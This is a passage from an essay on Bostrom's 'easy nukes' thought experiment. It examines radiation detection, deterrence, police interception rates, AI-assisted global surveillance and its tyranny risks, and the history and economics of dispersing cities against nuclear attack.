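After the first Soviet test in 1949, the American government set up Project Screwdriver to study the problem of smuggled bombs, and in August 1954 it began installing secret detectors in an operation called Doorstop. It had only six large detectors, each an 800-pound steel cabinet, and put five in New York and one in San Antonio. So few could be useful because the planners expected Moscow to trust only a few senior diplomats with a bomb, and Soviet-bloc diplomats could enter the country at only a few places. As far as the public knows, the detectors found no bombs in 16 years. They did find uranium ore, radioactive recording tape and quack medical devices containing radium. When a sealed diplomatic bag set off the alarm, customs inspectors had to let it through and telephone the FBI.

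Detectors have improved since then, but physics still limits them. Plutonium constantly gives off neutrons, which are hard to block. Weapons-grade uranium gives off much less radiation, and metal and plastic can absorb most of it. In *Detecting nuclear warheads* (1990), Fetter, Frolov and colleagues estimated that neutron or gamma-ray counters can detect an ordinary, unshielded warhead from tens of meters away.

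Extending that range is difficult. The signal falls with the square of the distance, while the natural background radiation stays the same. Counting for longer helps, but the random variation in the background also grows, with the square root of the counting time. The range *r* therefore grows only with the fourth root of the counting time *t*:

*r* ∝ *t*^(1/4).

A guard has to count radiation for 16 times as long to double a detector's range. A detector with a range of 20 meters covers about 1,250 square meters, so covering New York City would take more than 600,000 of them, and they would still miss a well-shielded bomb.

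Fetter and colleagues also describe more active methods. High-energy X-rays can reveal a warhead's dense core, or the shielding that hides it. A neutron beam can make the fissile material in an unshielded warhead split and give off radiation. The FBI wanted a neutron beam for Doorstop, but the accelerator would have been 70 feet long.

Bostrom's bomb contains no fissile material, so a radiation counter beside it would register only background radiation, and a neutron beam would cause no fission. An X-ray would show glass, metal and a battery, as it would in a telephone. Modern airport scanners make three-dimensional images and use AI to interpret them, so they might recognize the "particular configuration" if their programmers knew what it was. But an airport scanner can't stop a bomber who buys all the parts in the city he wants to destroy. Police could still find the bomb by opening containers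 with a screwdriver, as Oppenheimer suggested for hidden atomic bombs, but they would need to know which of several billion cupboards to open.

### Punishment, blame and persuasion

Detectors can also discourage attackers. The Congressional Research Service's *Detection of Nuclear Weapons and Materials* (2010) argues that improving detectors adds to deterrence by making terrorists less certain of getting a bomb past them. This is plausible for a group that has spent years acquiring one bomb. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, stresses that real smugglers are states or organizations with their own internal limits. But someone who can build another bomb tomorrow loses little if a guard finds the first one without finding its owner.

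Threats of punishment work on people who have something to lose. Roughly, a threat deters someone if the chance of punishment multiplied by the harm it would do them is greater than what they hope to gain. Albert Guay, who blew up an airliner for insurance money, needed to be alive and free to collect it, so he might have feared a bomb that the police were certain to trace. Andreas Lubitz, the Germanwings co-pilot, intended to die in the crash. Punishment is close to no loss for such a person, so raising the chance of capture makes no difference. Bostrom therefore considers deterrence inadequate even if every attacker were certain to be caught.

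Bombers would not be certain to get caught. Investigators can use isotopes in the debris of an ordinary nuclear bomb to trace it to a particular reactor or enrichment plant, but a bomb made of glass and batteries would leave no such trail, and the explosion would destroy any cameras and witnesses nearby. A bomber who used a timer could be in another country by then. Informers would also help less than usual, because a bomber working alone has no accomplice who could claim a reward, such as the one of up to $500,000 that American law has offered since 1955 for information about smuggled nuclear weapons.

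Governments could also try to reduce the number of people who want to destroy a city. Bostrom thinks that halving the apocalyptic residual might lower the total risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how destructive the next such technology would be, so nobody knows how many users it would take to devastate civilization. Halving the residual helps only if that number falls between the residual's old size and its new one. If the number is equally likely to lie in each of five ranges (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), halving the residual lowers the chance of devastation by log₁₀(2)/5, or about 6 percentage points.

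This argument is less discouraging for easy nukes, because the thought experiment specifies how destructive the bombs are. Half as many willing users would mean roughly half as many bombs. If attempts fell from 400 a year to 200, the remaining bombs could still wreck the world economy, but a fall from 50 to 25 might just save it. But nobody knows how to halve the number of willing users, and Bostrom doubts that anything short of re-engineering human nature worldwide would shrink it enough.

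### What the police manage now

Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's security service, said in October 2024 that MI5 and the police had disrupted 43 late-stage terrorist plots since March 2017. About 15 attacks went ahead in the same period, so the authorities stopped roughly three in four. In the United States, *Building on Clues* (2010), a study by Kevin Strom and colleagues, looked at 86 plots between 1999 and 2009, of which the authorities had foiled about four in five. Most of the foiled plots came to light because a police officer or a member of the public noticed something.

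These rates are very good for ordinary terrorism, but they would not be nearly good enough against easy nukes. If one person in a million is willing to use a bomb, police would have to stop about 8,200 attempts. The table also gives results for the low and high estimates of yearly attacks based on mass shootings and pilots.

| Share stopped | Explosions from 8,200 attempts | At 400 attempts a year | At 7 attempts a year |
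|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2,050 | 100 a year | almost 2 a year |
| 90% | 820 | 40 a year | one every 17 months |
| 99% | 82 | 4 a year | one every 14 years |
| 99.9% | 8 | one every 2.5 years | one every 140 years |
| 99.99% | 1 | one every 25 years | one every 1,400 years |

At the British rate, 2,050 bombs would get through. If they were hydrogen bombs in large cities, that would be well over the roughly 1,200 needed to kill 15 per cent of humanity. Stopping 99 per cent would probably avoid devastation as Bostrom defines it. Eighty-two bombs would still explode over fifty years, the worst crime wave in history, but most cities would survive. Making the loss of a city rare would require stopping about 99.99 per cent.

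Even the 75 per cent is too optimistic. The British and American counts leave out most attacks without a political motive, such as school shootings, and some of the foiled plots involved people whose "bombs" came from undercover agents and could never have exploded. (On the other hand, nobody can count the plots that people gave up early for fear of the police.)

The bigger difficulty is that police would have little time to discover a plot. Terrorist plots often take months, and every purchase, journey and conversation is a chance for somebody to notice. If a six-month plot has a 75 per cent chance of discovery, and the risk is the same every day, a one-day plot has a chance of only about 0.8 per cent. Some bombers would give themselves away before that day. Nearly half of public mass shooters in the United States told somebody about their plans. But even if every such remark reached the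 police in time, more than half of the attackers would have given no such warning.

Several layers of policing could stop more people than one. Two layers that each stop 99 per cent would together stop 99.99 per cent if they failed independently. But they would often miss the same people, because someone who lives alone, says nothing and has no criminal record is hard to find by any method.

### The High-tech Panopticon

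Bostrom's answer is to watch everyone, using an imagined system he calls the High-tech Panopticon, after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a single guard could look into any cell. Every person wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI classifies the wearer's activity, hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a "patriot monitoring station" watches the video. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or armed police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can monitor them. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them. Both AI and people monitor the officers for abuse.

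Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of everything such a system could do. The system is roughly the "tighter police state" that Edward Condon expected in 1946, but with more advanced technology.

Bostrom calculates that, at $140 per person per year, the system could monitor the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For 8.2 billion people, that comes to about $1.15 trillion, or 0.96 per cent of current world output of around $120 trillion at market exchange rates. At purchasing-power parity, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries, world output is around $210 trillion and the share is 0.55 per cent. In 2019, when he published the figure, the cost would have been about 1.2 per cent at market rates, so his claim was true only at purchasing-power parity. If the $140 has risen with American prices since then, it is now about $180, and the cost at market rates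 is again about 1.2 per cent.

Purchasing-power parity is a fair measure for officers' wages, which are low in poor countries, but not for cameras and computer chips, which cost much the same everywhere. The difference hardly matters to the argument, since the world already spends more than 2 per cent of its output on armed forces. Bostrom even expects the system to save money by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime and cutting much of the cost of courts and prisons.

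The $140 itself is only an "if", however. One compressed video stream of a megabit per second adds up to almost 11 gigabytes a day. For everyone on Earth, that is about 32 billion terabytes a year, several times as much data as the whole internet carries now. Tags could avoid this by analyzing the video themselves and sending only what looked suspicious, but then they would need better processors and batteries. (In Bostrom's world, it would also be unfortunate to issue everyone with a battery.)

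According to Bostrom, the success of such a system depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether the system can tell them from innocent behavior. Easy nukes would be hard to police on all three counts, since the preparations might take an afternoon and involve only objects that everybody handles. Intervening is also dangerous, because a freedom officer who calls to ask about the glass and the battery warns the bomber, who may already be in the middle of a city with a nearly finished bomb. The police would have to recognize the preparations early and arrive before the bomb was finished.

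### AI as the watcher

Until recently, a shortage of watchers limited every secret police force. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 employees and well over 150,000 informers in a country of 16 million, yet it could not follow most citizens closely. At the same ratio, the world would need more than 120 million watchers.

AI has removed much of this limit. As of 2026, AI models can transcribe speech in dozens of languages, read documents and screens, describe what people in a video are doing, and search recordings for a described event. Analyzing one low-resolution image per second around the clock would have cost roughly $200 per person per year at Google's 2025 prices for its cheapest current Gemini model. That is close to Bostrom's $140, and prices for a given quality of AI have been falling fast.

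Doing it for everyone would mean processing about 1.4 quintillion tokens a month (tokens are the small units into which AI models divide text and images). In October 2025 Google said it was processing about 1.3 quadrillion a month across all its products, roughly a thousandth of that. The industry has grown a great deal since then, but nobody could run a worldwide Panopticon this year.

AI systems are also much better at finding known people than at detecting unknown intentions. In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces with live facial recognition and reported only ten false alerts. At that rate, scanning everyone on Earth once would produce about 27,000 false alerts. But the system compares each face with a list of people the police already want, and the typical easy-nukes bomber would not be on any list.

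The AI would need a description or examples of the bomb to recognize it. Before the first explosion, there would be no examples. Afterward, someone would have to put the secret configuration into a system that thousands of engineers maintain, and officers would also have to know it to tell a bomb from a harmless device. With so many people knowing the secret, it would leak. The Panopticon would therefore suit a world in which the method was already public.

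### A thousand suspects for each plotter

Even a very accurate system produces huge numbers of false alarms when it searches for something very rare. Let *b* be the share of people who are plotters, *s* the share of plotters whom the system flags, and *f* the share of innocent people whom it flags by mistake. The number of innocent suspects for each plotter is then approximately

*f* / (*b* × *s*).

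If one person in a million were a plotter, a system that flagged every plotter and only 0.1 per cent of innocent people would flag about 1,000 innocent people for each plotter. Worldwide, it would flag 8.2 million innocent people, nearly three-quarters as many as are in prison today.

Bostrom thinks that after losing a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter, which means detaining anyone with a 1 per cent chance of being a plotter. A false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would be ten times too high, so the system could flag at most one innocent person in 10,000.

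The true ratio of innocent suspects to plotters could be much worse, because 1,000 to one assumes that all 8,200 plotters are active when the system checks. If they act at different times over fifty years, only about 160 are active in any year. Flagging 0.1 per cent of people once a year would then produce about 50,000 innocent suspects for each plotter. A tag that monitors people continuously could make new mistakes every day.

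A false alarm could lead to a short police check rather than prison. If the system flagged 8.2 million people a day and an officer spent ten minutes on each, it would take about 170,000 officers working eight hours a day, a number the world could easily employ. Most of the people flagged would turn out to be repairing a car or replacing a window.

The checks would also let some bombers go, though. To stop 99.99 per cent of plotters, the AI and the officers together may overlook only one in 10,000. Bostrom mentions a variant in which 100 random citizens watch each anonymized video and vote, and the authorities see it only if at least ten find it suspicious. If each citizen had a 20 per cent chance of suspecting a real plotter and a 3 per cent chance of suspecting an innocent person, and they judged independently, the panel would forward only about one innocent person in 1,100. It would also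 forward 99.8 per cent of plotters, which is short of the 99.99 per cent needed.

That is impressive for such poor judges, but the panel would still let 20 of every 10,000 plotters go. Requiring only five votes would catch nearly all of them, but would also forward about 18 per cent of the innocent people. The judgments wouldn't be fully independent either, since all 100 citizens would watch the same video, and a clever plotter who fooled one would probably fool most of them. At 8.2 million alerts a day, the average person would have to watch a video every ten days.

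Bostrom also suggests tagging only the people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern." Most people would then not have to wear a tag, and false alarms would fall in proportion. But this smaller system could stop only attackers the police had already listed, like Anders Breivik, and not unknown ones like George Metesky.

### States that refuse

One country's system, however good, doesn't cover people in other countries. Bostrom's main example is a biological weapon that could kill billions after a single release. Every state would then have to watch its citizens with almost perfect reliability. He compares even an otherwise well-run state that refused, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

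A single refusal would do less damage with easy nukes, because each bomb destroys one city. A country of ten million people would have about ten willing users, who could ruin that country but not civilization. The overall interception rate would still suffer. If a share *r* of humanity lives outside the system and the system stops a share *s* of the attackers inside it, the share who get through is

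*r* + (1 − *r*) × (1 − *s*).

If 5 per cent of the world's people lived in countries that refused to join the system, at least 5 per cent of attackers would get through, or about 410 of the 8,200. Keeping that share below one in 10,000 would require fewer than 820,000 people, about the population of Bhutan, to live outside the system, and no failures inside it.

The refusing country would also attract people who wanted to build bombs without interference and ship them abroad. Its neighbors could close the border and search every cargo, but they would be looking for glass, metal and batteries, which are found in many ordinary goods. They would have a strong motive to invade instead, but the country might have easy bombs of its own to use against them.

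Bostrom concludes that stabilizing such a world takes effective global governance as well as policing. In theory, one superpower strong enough to impose the system on everybody else would be enough. The governance need not be democratic or able to make states cooperate on anything else.

History gives little reason to expect voluntary cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union lived under the threat of nuclear war for decades, and Bostrom estimates that the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms, yet the two countries never agreed to get rid of their weapons. In 1946 the Soviet Union would not even let foreigners into its uranium mines, and the Panopticon would require countries to accept foreign monitoring of people's bedrooms. The most encouraging case he mentions is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the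 ozone layer. But those chemicals came from a fairly small number of factories, and industry found substitutes.

The loss of several cities would create far more urgency than damage to the ozone layer did. It might also make governments trust each other less, especially if each suspected the others of having planted the bombs.

### Tyranny and the growth of the residual

A government that can stop every bomber can also stop every strike, protest and opposition newspaper. Bostrom accepts that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and help an intolerant majority impose its views. People who believed that everything they did was recorded might become timid and conventional. If a vicious ideology or a narrow interest group captured a world government, no other country would remain as an example of a different way to live, and the regime might last indefinitely.

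Ćirković argues that surveillance could also increase the danger it is meant to reduce. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution, Red Guards beat Ye's father to death in front of her, and the authorities send her to a labor brigade. She comes to despise humanity. Later, while working at a radio station, she receives a message from an alien civilization and invites the aliens to invade. She then leads a movement to help them.

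Ćirković thinks totalitarianism radicalizes real people in two ways. Some embrace a regime's cult of death, as Spanish fascists did with the slogan "Long live death!" Others become so disillusioned that they lose all empathy. He describes a vicious circle in which policing that gradually turned into totalitarianism would create more would-be destroyers, who would then seem to justify more policing.

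The danger from this circle depends on how well the surveillance works. If it stops a share *s* of attackers but multiplies their number by *m*, the number of explosions changes by a factor of *m* × (1 − *s*). A system that stopped 75 per cent of attackers would lead to more explosions if it more than quadrupled their number. One that stopped 99 per cent would do so only if it increased their number more than a hundredfold. The objection is therefore strong against mediocre surveillance, which can be oppressive enough to create more attackers than it stops, but much weaker against the nearly perfect kind Bostrom has in mind.

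Ćirković also offers little evidence about the size of the effect. His main illustration is fictional. The attackers who most resemble Bostrom's bombers, such as Bartkus, Lubitz and the members of Aum Shinrikyo, mostly grew up in democracies. Totalitarian states have killed tens of millions of people, but through officials who followed orders. Still, nobody has tried worldwide surveillance, and it might provoke a kind of despair that ordinary dictatorship doesn't.

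He proposes resisting totalitarian ideologies and deradicalizing people who might otherwise join the residual. He suspects deradicalization would be easiest with people who began by opposing a tyranny, since their opposition suggests a sound moral sense. He expects these efforts to gain time, not to reduce the residual to zero. They seem worth making in any case, but against easy nukes they have the same weakness as other attempts to change people's motives, because even one person in a million willing to use a bomb is too many.

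### Building it before it is needed

Bostrom doubts that there would be time to build the Panopticon if we waited until somebody discovered an easy way to destroy cities. Building a reliable system would take years, and negotiating a treaty could take decades. In a bad case, the first attacks might come hours or days after the discovery, for example if a blogger noticed a destructive use for a newly published result.

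He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off. This risks what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who warns that officials might use cameras in people's homes properly for many years, until someone came to power who used them against the public. By then the system would be hard to dismantle.

Bostrom replies that a careful project in calm times might reduce the risk of tyranny if it replaced a reckless one that a frightened government would otherwise start in a crisis. That could happen, and governments passed sweeping surveillance laws within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks. But the careful project would certainly create the machinery of surveillance, even if the crisis never came, so his reply is convincing only to someone who already thinks a Type-1 vulnerability is fairly likely.

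### Surveillance with limits

Better design might make surveillance less dangerous. Bostrom suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent bodies must give permission before the system operates, and each official sees only the information needed for a particular decision. Airports already use a simple version. The first body scanners showed officers a revealing image of each passenger. After privacy advocates protested, according to Air & Space Magazine, airports adopted scanners that mark suspicious objects on a generic human outline, so the officer learns only where to search.

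Cryptography can enforce the permissions too. A programmer can divide the key to the recordings among seven institutions so that any five, but no fewer, can unlock them. If each institution independently has a 10 per cent chance of becoming corrupt, the chance that at least five do is about one in 5,700. Real institutions are less independent, since a dictator who captures the government may replace all seven heads in a week. Getting their approval also takes time, and five institutions would have to agree within minutes to stop an easy bomb. They could approve one narrow kind of search in advance, but then they would no longer check each use.

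Nielsen is very reluctant to accept the Panopticon and suspects there are other ways out, but he thinks the idea deserves more than a reflexive dismissal. He asks whether anyone could develop "provably beneficial surveillance", which would guarantee liberties at least as good as today's while detecting and suppressing catastrophic threats. It would protect many kinds of privacy and leave most science and technology free. He uses "provable" to mean mathematical proof where possible and very strong practical safeguards elsewhere.

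He is somewhat encouraged that large technology companies seem to have done little harm to individuals, although Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about most citizens. He also notes that most past surveillance systems had little outside oversight, no competition, and no independent parties with different motives doing part of the work. Their designers put the regime first, so there may be plenty of room for improvement. He cites the encrypted messaging service Signal as an example of what is possible when the people in charge put users first.

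The comparison with Apple is limited because Apple can't arrest anyone and its customers can buy another phone. Nielsen describes surveillance as naturally a monopoly, and a system that had to cover everyone would leave people no alternative. He presents the proposal as a sketch and leaves the design to future work. The hardest part of that work for easy nukes would be defining what the system may look for. A plutonium detector can ignore nearly everything people own, but a detector for a bomb made of glass, metal and a battery would have to examine the contents of every home, even if safeguards limited who saw the results.

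## Would spreading people out save them?

Spreading people out would save most of the people small nuclear bombs would otherwise kill, because each bomb wrecks a fixed area and fewer people would be in it. Dispersal would help much less against hydrogen bombs. Unlike a shelter, it works without warning, but people would have to give up their cities.

### The plans of 1945 and 1946

Szilard was one of the first to raise the idea. In December 1945 he told a Senate committee that relocating American industry and people would take ten years and cost $20 billion a year, according to *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*, a newspaper report. He thought the Soviet Union would need only two or three years, so the United States would start an atomic arms race at a disadvantage.

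The best-known plan, by Edward Teller and the economists Jacob Marschak and Lawrence Klein, appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in April 1946. Ptak (2010), a bookseller who thinks the idea was mad, summarizes it in a blog post. Everyone in American cities of more than 50,000 people would move to new towns, built along a national grid of lines that bent where the terrain required. Builders would put up 20 million homes, enough for about half the population. Industry would go underground where possible, but Marschak, Teller and Klein rejected underground cities as too expensive. They expected the work to take ten years and cost $200 billion, the same as Szilard's total.

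A long, thin city usually loses less to one bomb than a compact one. Suppose two cities each cover nine square miles, one a square and the other a ribbon one mile wide. A Hiroshima-sized bomb exploding high above the center would destroy most houses in about 41 per cent of the square city and 23 per cent of the ribbon. If the same bomb went off on the ground, the figures would be 16 and 14 per cent, because the circle of destruction would be only a little wider than the ribbon. Building ribbon cities was therefore a sensible defense against bombers, but it would help little against a small bomb in a van.

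The $200 billion was nearly a year's national output, but Ptak thinks it was far too low, and he is probably right. A cheap new suburban house cost about $8,000 in the late 1940s, so the homes alone would have cost $160 billion, leaving $40 billion for all the factories, schools, roads and water mains. He also doubts that anyone could have built so much in ten years, but the schedule was less absurd than he suggests. Americans built about 15 million homes in the 1950s, though mostly in suburbs.

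### What the US government did

American officials took a more modest version of dispersal seriously. In *War against the Center*, the historian Galison traces their interest to the US Strategic Bombing Survey, which studied the damage from Allied bombing in Germany and Japan. Its staff noticed that the major factories of Hiroshima stood on the edge of the city and escaped serious damage. They asked what the same bomb would do to an American city, and in 1946 recommended partial dispersal.

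Little happened until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. In July 1951 members of Congress from the industrial states of the Northeast and the Great Lakes defeated a proposal to push new defense plants into less populated inland areas, according to Time's *National Affairs Spread Out*. President Truman acted by executive order the next month. Companies that wanted tax breaks, scarce materials or defense contracts would generally have to build new plants 10 to 20 miles from existing industrial centers.

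As Galison describes, the Commerce Department taught communities to find their own danger zones. Planners laid transparent four-mile circles over a map and moved them until they enclosed 200,000 residents or 16,000 workers in important industries. They joined these areas to mark the likely target and drew a safety line ten miles outside it. By mid-1955, projects worth $30 billion had qualified for tax relief.

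The policy didn't empty any cities, because it applied mainly to new and expanding plants. In *Statement of Policy on Industrial Dispersion*, Truman (1951) explained that industry was efficient partly because it was concentrated, and that breaking up established centers might make "the remedy become worse than the ill". Moving existing plants would also have been very expensive. In 1954, steel industry leaders estimated that ten hydrogen bombs could destroy three-quarters of American steelmaking. They recommended dispersing a quarter of it, at a cost of about $10 billion. The 1946 plan would have had about four times that much left after paying for the homes.

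Larger bombs then made the safety distances obsolete. The physicist Lapp, in *Civil Defenses Outmoded by New H-Bombs*, noted that the Hiroshima bomb had struck about 7 square miles, while the American hydrogen bomb tested in November 1952 spread its blast and heat over 300 square miles. A circle that large has a radius of nearly ten miles, so one such bomb could cover the whole distance between a city and its relocated factories. Time's *Science The New Improved Attack* reports Teller's earlier warning that the first atomic bombs were hurried attempts and that later ones might easily be far more powerful.

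In 1955 the Pentagon worried that little industry had moved, and Time's *Better Defense and Better Business* reported that 15 well-aimed hydrogen bombs could destroy two-fifths of the country's industrial capacity. Ptak (2015) quotes an admission from 1960 civil defense hearings that "there is no active program of dispersion". Americans were moving to the suburbs in great numbers by then, but mainly for cheaper houses, easier driving and, in many cases, racial segregation. *Military Technology and the Survival of Cities*, a study Clark Abt led for the Pentagon, still found that moderate dispersal combined with fallout shelters would save more for the money than blast shelters or missile defenses.

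### How thinly people would have to live

A 15-kiloton bomb exploded on the ground destroys most houses over about 4 square kilometers. Fire and lighter damage extend farther, so suppose it wrecks 5 to 10 square kilometers and, pessimistically, kills everyone there. The table shows how many people would die at different population densities, and how much land 8.2 billion people would take up at each density.

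| People per square km | Similar place today | People in the wrecked area | Land for everyone (million square km) | Share of all land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | Paris | 100,000 to 200,000 | 0.4 | 0.3% |
| 5,000 | London | 25,000 to 50,000 | 1.6 | 1% |
| 1,000 | Average American urban area | 5,000 to 10,000 | 8.2 | 5.5% |
| 500 | The Netherlands | 2,500 to 5,000 | 16 | 11% |
| 100 | France as a whole | 500 to 1,000 | 82 | 55% |

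If people lived at a density of 100 per square kilometer, a bomb would kill fewer people than some earthquakes. But at that density, everyone would take up more than half of the world's land, or about four-fifths of the land that isn't ice, desert or bare rock. Farms could fit between the houses, but forests and wild country would mostly disappear.

Moderate spreading provides most of the benefit. Moving from the density of Paris to that of an American suburb cuts the deaths per bomb by 95 per cent, and at that density all of humanity would fit into an area slightly smaller than Brazil. Spreading out further, to 100 people per square kilometer, would take ten times as much land and prevent only another 4.5 per cent of the original deaths.

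This protects very well against small bombs. If one person in a million used one, the 8,200 bombs would kill 41 to 82 million people in a suburban world, or at most 1 per cent of humanity. But a one-megaton bomb wrecks about 16 times the area. At suburban density it would kill 80,000 to 160,000 people, about as many as the Hiroshima bomb killed. 8,200 of these would kill 8 to 16 per cent of humanity, a range that includes Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent. Only the much thinner settlement would keep deaths from hydrogen bombs well below that threshold.

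### The price of losing cities

People in dense places produce more, partly because firms are close to customers and suppliers, and workers can easily change jobs. Economists usually find that doubling the density of a place raises productivity by 2 to 8 per cent. Estimates tend to be lower when they account for cities attracting highly skilled people. Going from 20,000 people per square kilometer, about the density of Paris, to 1,000 means halving the density a little over four times, which would reduce a worker's output by 8 to 28 per cent. Going down to 100 would reduce it by 14 to 44 per cent. Most people already live less densely than Parisians and would lose less.

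All of these losses are smaller than the drop of more than 50% in world GDP that Bostrom counts as devastation. The estimate for 1,000 people per square kilometer is fairly believable, because rich places that sparse already exist. Greater Atlanta, for example, has about five million people at under 800 per square kilometer. A bomb's death toll depends on how many people live within a kilometer or so, while a business depends more on how many people can reach it within an hour. With cars, a place can have few people within a kilometer and still have many within an hour's drive.

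The estimate for 100 is much less reliable. Economists derived their figures by comparing places in a world that has big cities, and a French village benefits from medicines, software and machines developed elsewhere. Nobody knows how productive the villages would be if there were only villages.

Moving people would also be expensive. Rehousing half of a country under the 1946 plan would have cost almost a year of that country's output. At the same ratio, rehousing half of humanity now would cost about $120 trillion, or a tenth of world output every year for ten years. If the cost were three times as high, the yearly bill would exceed everything the world now invests in a year. Construction counts toward GDP, so this would not necessarily cross Bostrom's economic threshold, but people would have much less left to live on.

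If the bombs were already going off, about 200 million people would also die during the ten years of building. This assumes 400 small bombs a year, with deaths per bomb falling steadily from 100,000 to almost nothing as people moved.

### Cities that came back

Governments might not need to order anyone to leave, since people flee the cities in Bostrom's story. But history suggests they come back when the bombing stops. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, Davis and Weinstein studied 303 Japanese cities before and after the Second World War. American bombers attacked 66 of them and destroyed about half the built-up area in the median city, while most of the others suffered hardly any damage.

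Davis and Weinstein tested whether the cities that shrank most between 1940 and 1947 grew fastest afterward. A coefficient of 0 between the two growth rates would mean the losses were permanent, and −1 would mean the cities recovered completely. For growth up to 1960, the coefficient was −1.05, or −0.76 after allowing for each city's prewar growth. With the same allowance, it was −1.03 for growth up to 1965, so the typical city had regained its relative size within 20 years. Government reconstruction money explained very little of this recovery.

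Hiroshima returned to its prewar trend, though somewhat more slowly than other cities. Returning refugees can't fully explain this, because the atomic bomb killed at least a fifth of the city's people, and many Japanese feared radiation and discriminated against survivors. Takeda and Yamagishi (2024), in *The economic dynamics of city structure*, found that even the city's internal layout recovered within five years, with the center again the densest part. They explain this by the advantages of being near other people and businesses, but their model also has an equilibrium in which the center never recovers, so the recovery depended partly on people expecting others to return.

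Bombed cities don't always recover. According to Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, later researchers found that those in West Germany recovered much as Japan's had, while those in East Germany did not. All of these cities also had peace in which to recover. Davis and Weinstein chose the bombing of Japan because it was so clearly a temporary shock, with the heaviest raids concentrated in five months.

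### A threat that never ends

Cities have also lived with long campaigns of violence. Shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the economists Edward Glaeser and Jesse Shapiro studied cities such as London, Jerusalem and Tel Aviv. Writing for the Manhattan Institute ten years later, Glaeser recalled that they had found little evidence that the threat of terrorism affected how well cities did. They argued that violence can even make cities more attractive, because people defend themselves better in groups and attacks on transport make it more useful to live close together. Neither advantage would help much against easy nukes, since a group of people would be a better target.

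In *Terrorism and the Resilience of Cities*, Harrigan and Martin (2002) explain that a single attack destroys buildings but leaves the reasons for having a city intact, while a continuing threat acts like a tax on being there, in the form of insurance, security, delays and fear. They include this "terror tax" in two economic models.

In their first model, cities exist because firms and workers benefit from a large shared labor market. At the start, 80.5 per cent of both are in the city. A tax of 1 per cent of firms' costs reduces this to 80 per cent, and a tax of 5 per cent to 76.3 per cent. At 7 per cent the city disappears, because each departure makes it less useful to those who remain. The result is almost the same if the burden falls on frightened workers who demand higher wages. In the second model, cities exist because transport is expensive, and the city disappears at 6.3 per cent.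 Once that city empties, it stays empty even if the threat goes away.

Harrigan and Martin didn't expect New York to come close to these figures. They put the damage from the 2001 attacks at no more than 2.5 per cent of the city's annual output, and insurance and federal aid covered most of it. They also think real cities are tougher than either model, because each model includes only one reason people live in cities.

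Easy nukes would act as a much heavier tax on city life. At the low estimate of seven small bombs a year, people in cities of at least a million would each have about a one in 2,400 chance of being killed each year. American regulators value preventing one death at about $13 million, roughly 200 times a typical full-time worker's annual pay. By that measure, the risk would be equivalent to losing about 8 per cent of a worker's pay, slightly more than the 7 per cent at which the city in the first model disappears.

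London's experience suggests that cities could bear this risk. German bombs and missiles killed about 30,000 Londoners during the Second World War, a slightly higher yearly risk, and the city kept working, though more than a million people left for part of the war. But people in Bostrom's world couldn't expect the danger to end, as Londoners could. At 400 bombs a year, the yearly risk would be about one in 42, and it is hard to imagine that anyone who could afford to leave would stay. The cities would then probably empty without a government plan, and in a far less orderly way than under the 1946 plan.

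### Fallout and things that cannot move

People who had left the cities would still face fallout. If the contaminated area is proportional to the yield, scaling down from the Castle Bravo test suggests that a 15-kiloton bomb would endanger about 18 square kilometers, roughly two to four times the area it wrecks. Many people downwind would have time to leave, and leaving would be easier without a city's traffic jams.

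Hydrogen bombs would be much worse. By the same proportion, 400 one-megaton bombs a year would contaminate about 480,000 square kilometers, nearly the area of Spain. In a suburban world the size of Brazil, each neighborhood would have to evacuate about once every 17 years on average. People could live fairly normally between evacuations, but they would struggle to maintain farms and factories.

Dispersing industry can work surprisingly well. In August 1943 American bombers attacked Schweinfurt, where German factories made about half of the country's ball bearings. As Galison recounts, the Germans had moved half of that production elsewhere within a year, and they never ran short of bearings. They scattered their aircraft factories over hundreds of sites, many in forest clearings, and built more aircraft in 1944 than the year before. But they could not disperse their power stations, and their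 planners feared the Allies would notice this. Only two plants in Germany made the lead compound needed for aviation fuel.

The modern economy has similar weak points. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced computer chips, and a few dozen ports handle most container traffic. A port needs deep water and a dam needs a valley, so neither can be split into a hundred small ones. Dispersed people would also depend more on roads, pipes and cables, because everything would have farther to travel.

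Communications are easier to spread out. Around 1960, the engineer Paul Baran at the RAND Corporation designed a network with no central exchange. It split messages into pieces that could take any surviving route. He calculated that with about three times the minimum number of links, nearly three-quarters of the stations could probably still communicate with one another after an attack. Electricity generation is also easier to spread out now than in 1944, because a house can have its own solar panels, but the panels are mostly glass and the house needs a battery for solar power at night.

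### Policing people who live far apart

Scattered people are harder to watch. In a dispersed world, many people would live in places like the farm that gave Anders Breivik cover. Distance would also slow the police. If each patrol covered everything within 10 kilometers, it would take about 26,000 patrols to cover a suburban world, and 260,000 at a density of 100 people per square kilometer. The world has more than enough police for either, but an officer who takes ten minutes to arrive may be too late to stop an easy bomb.

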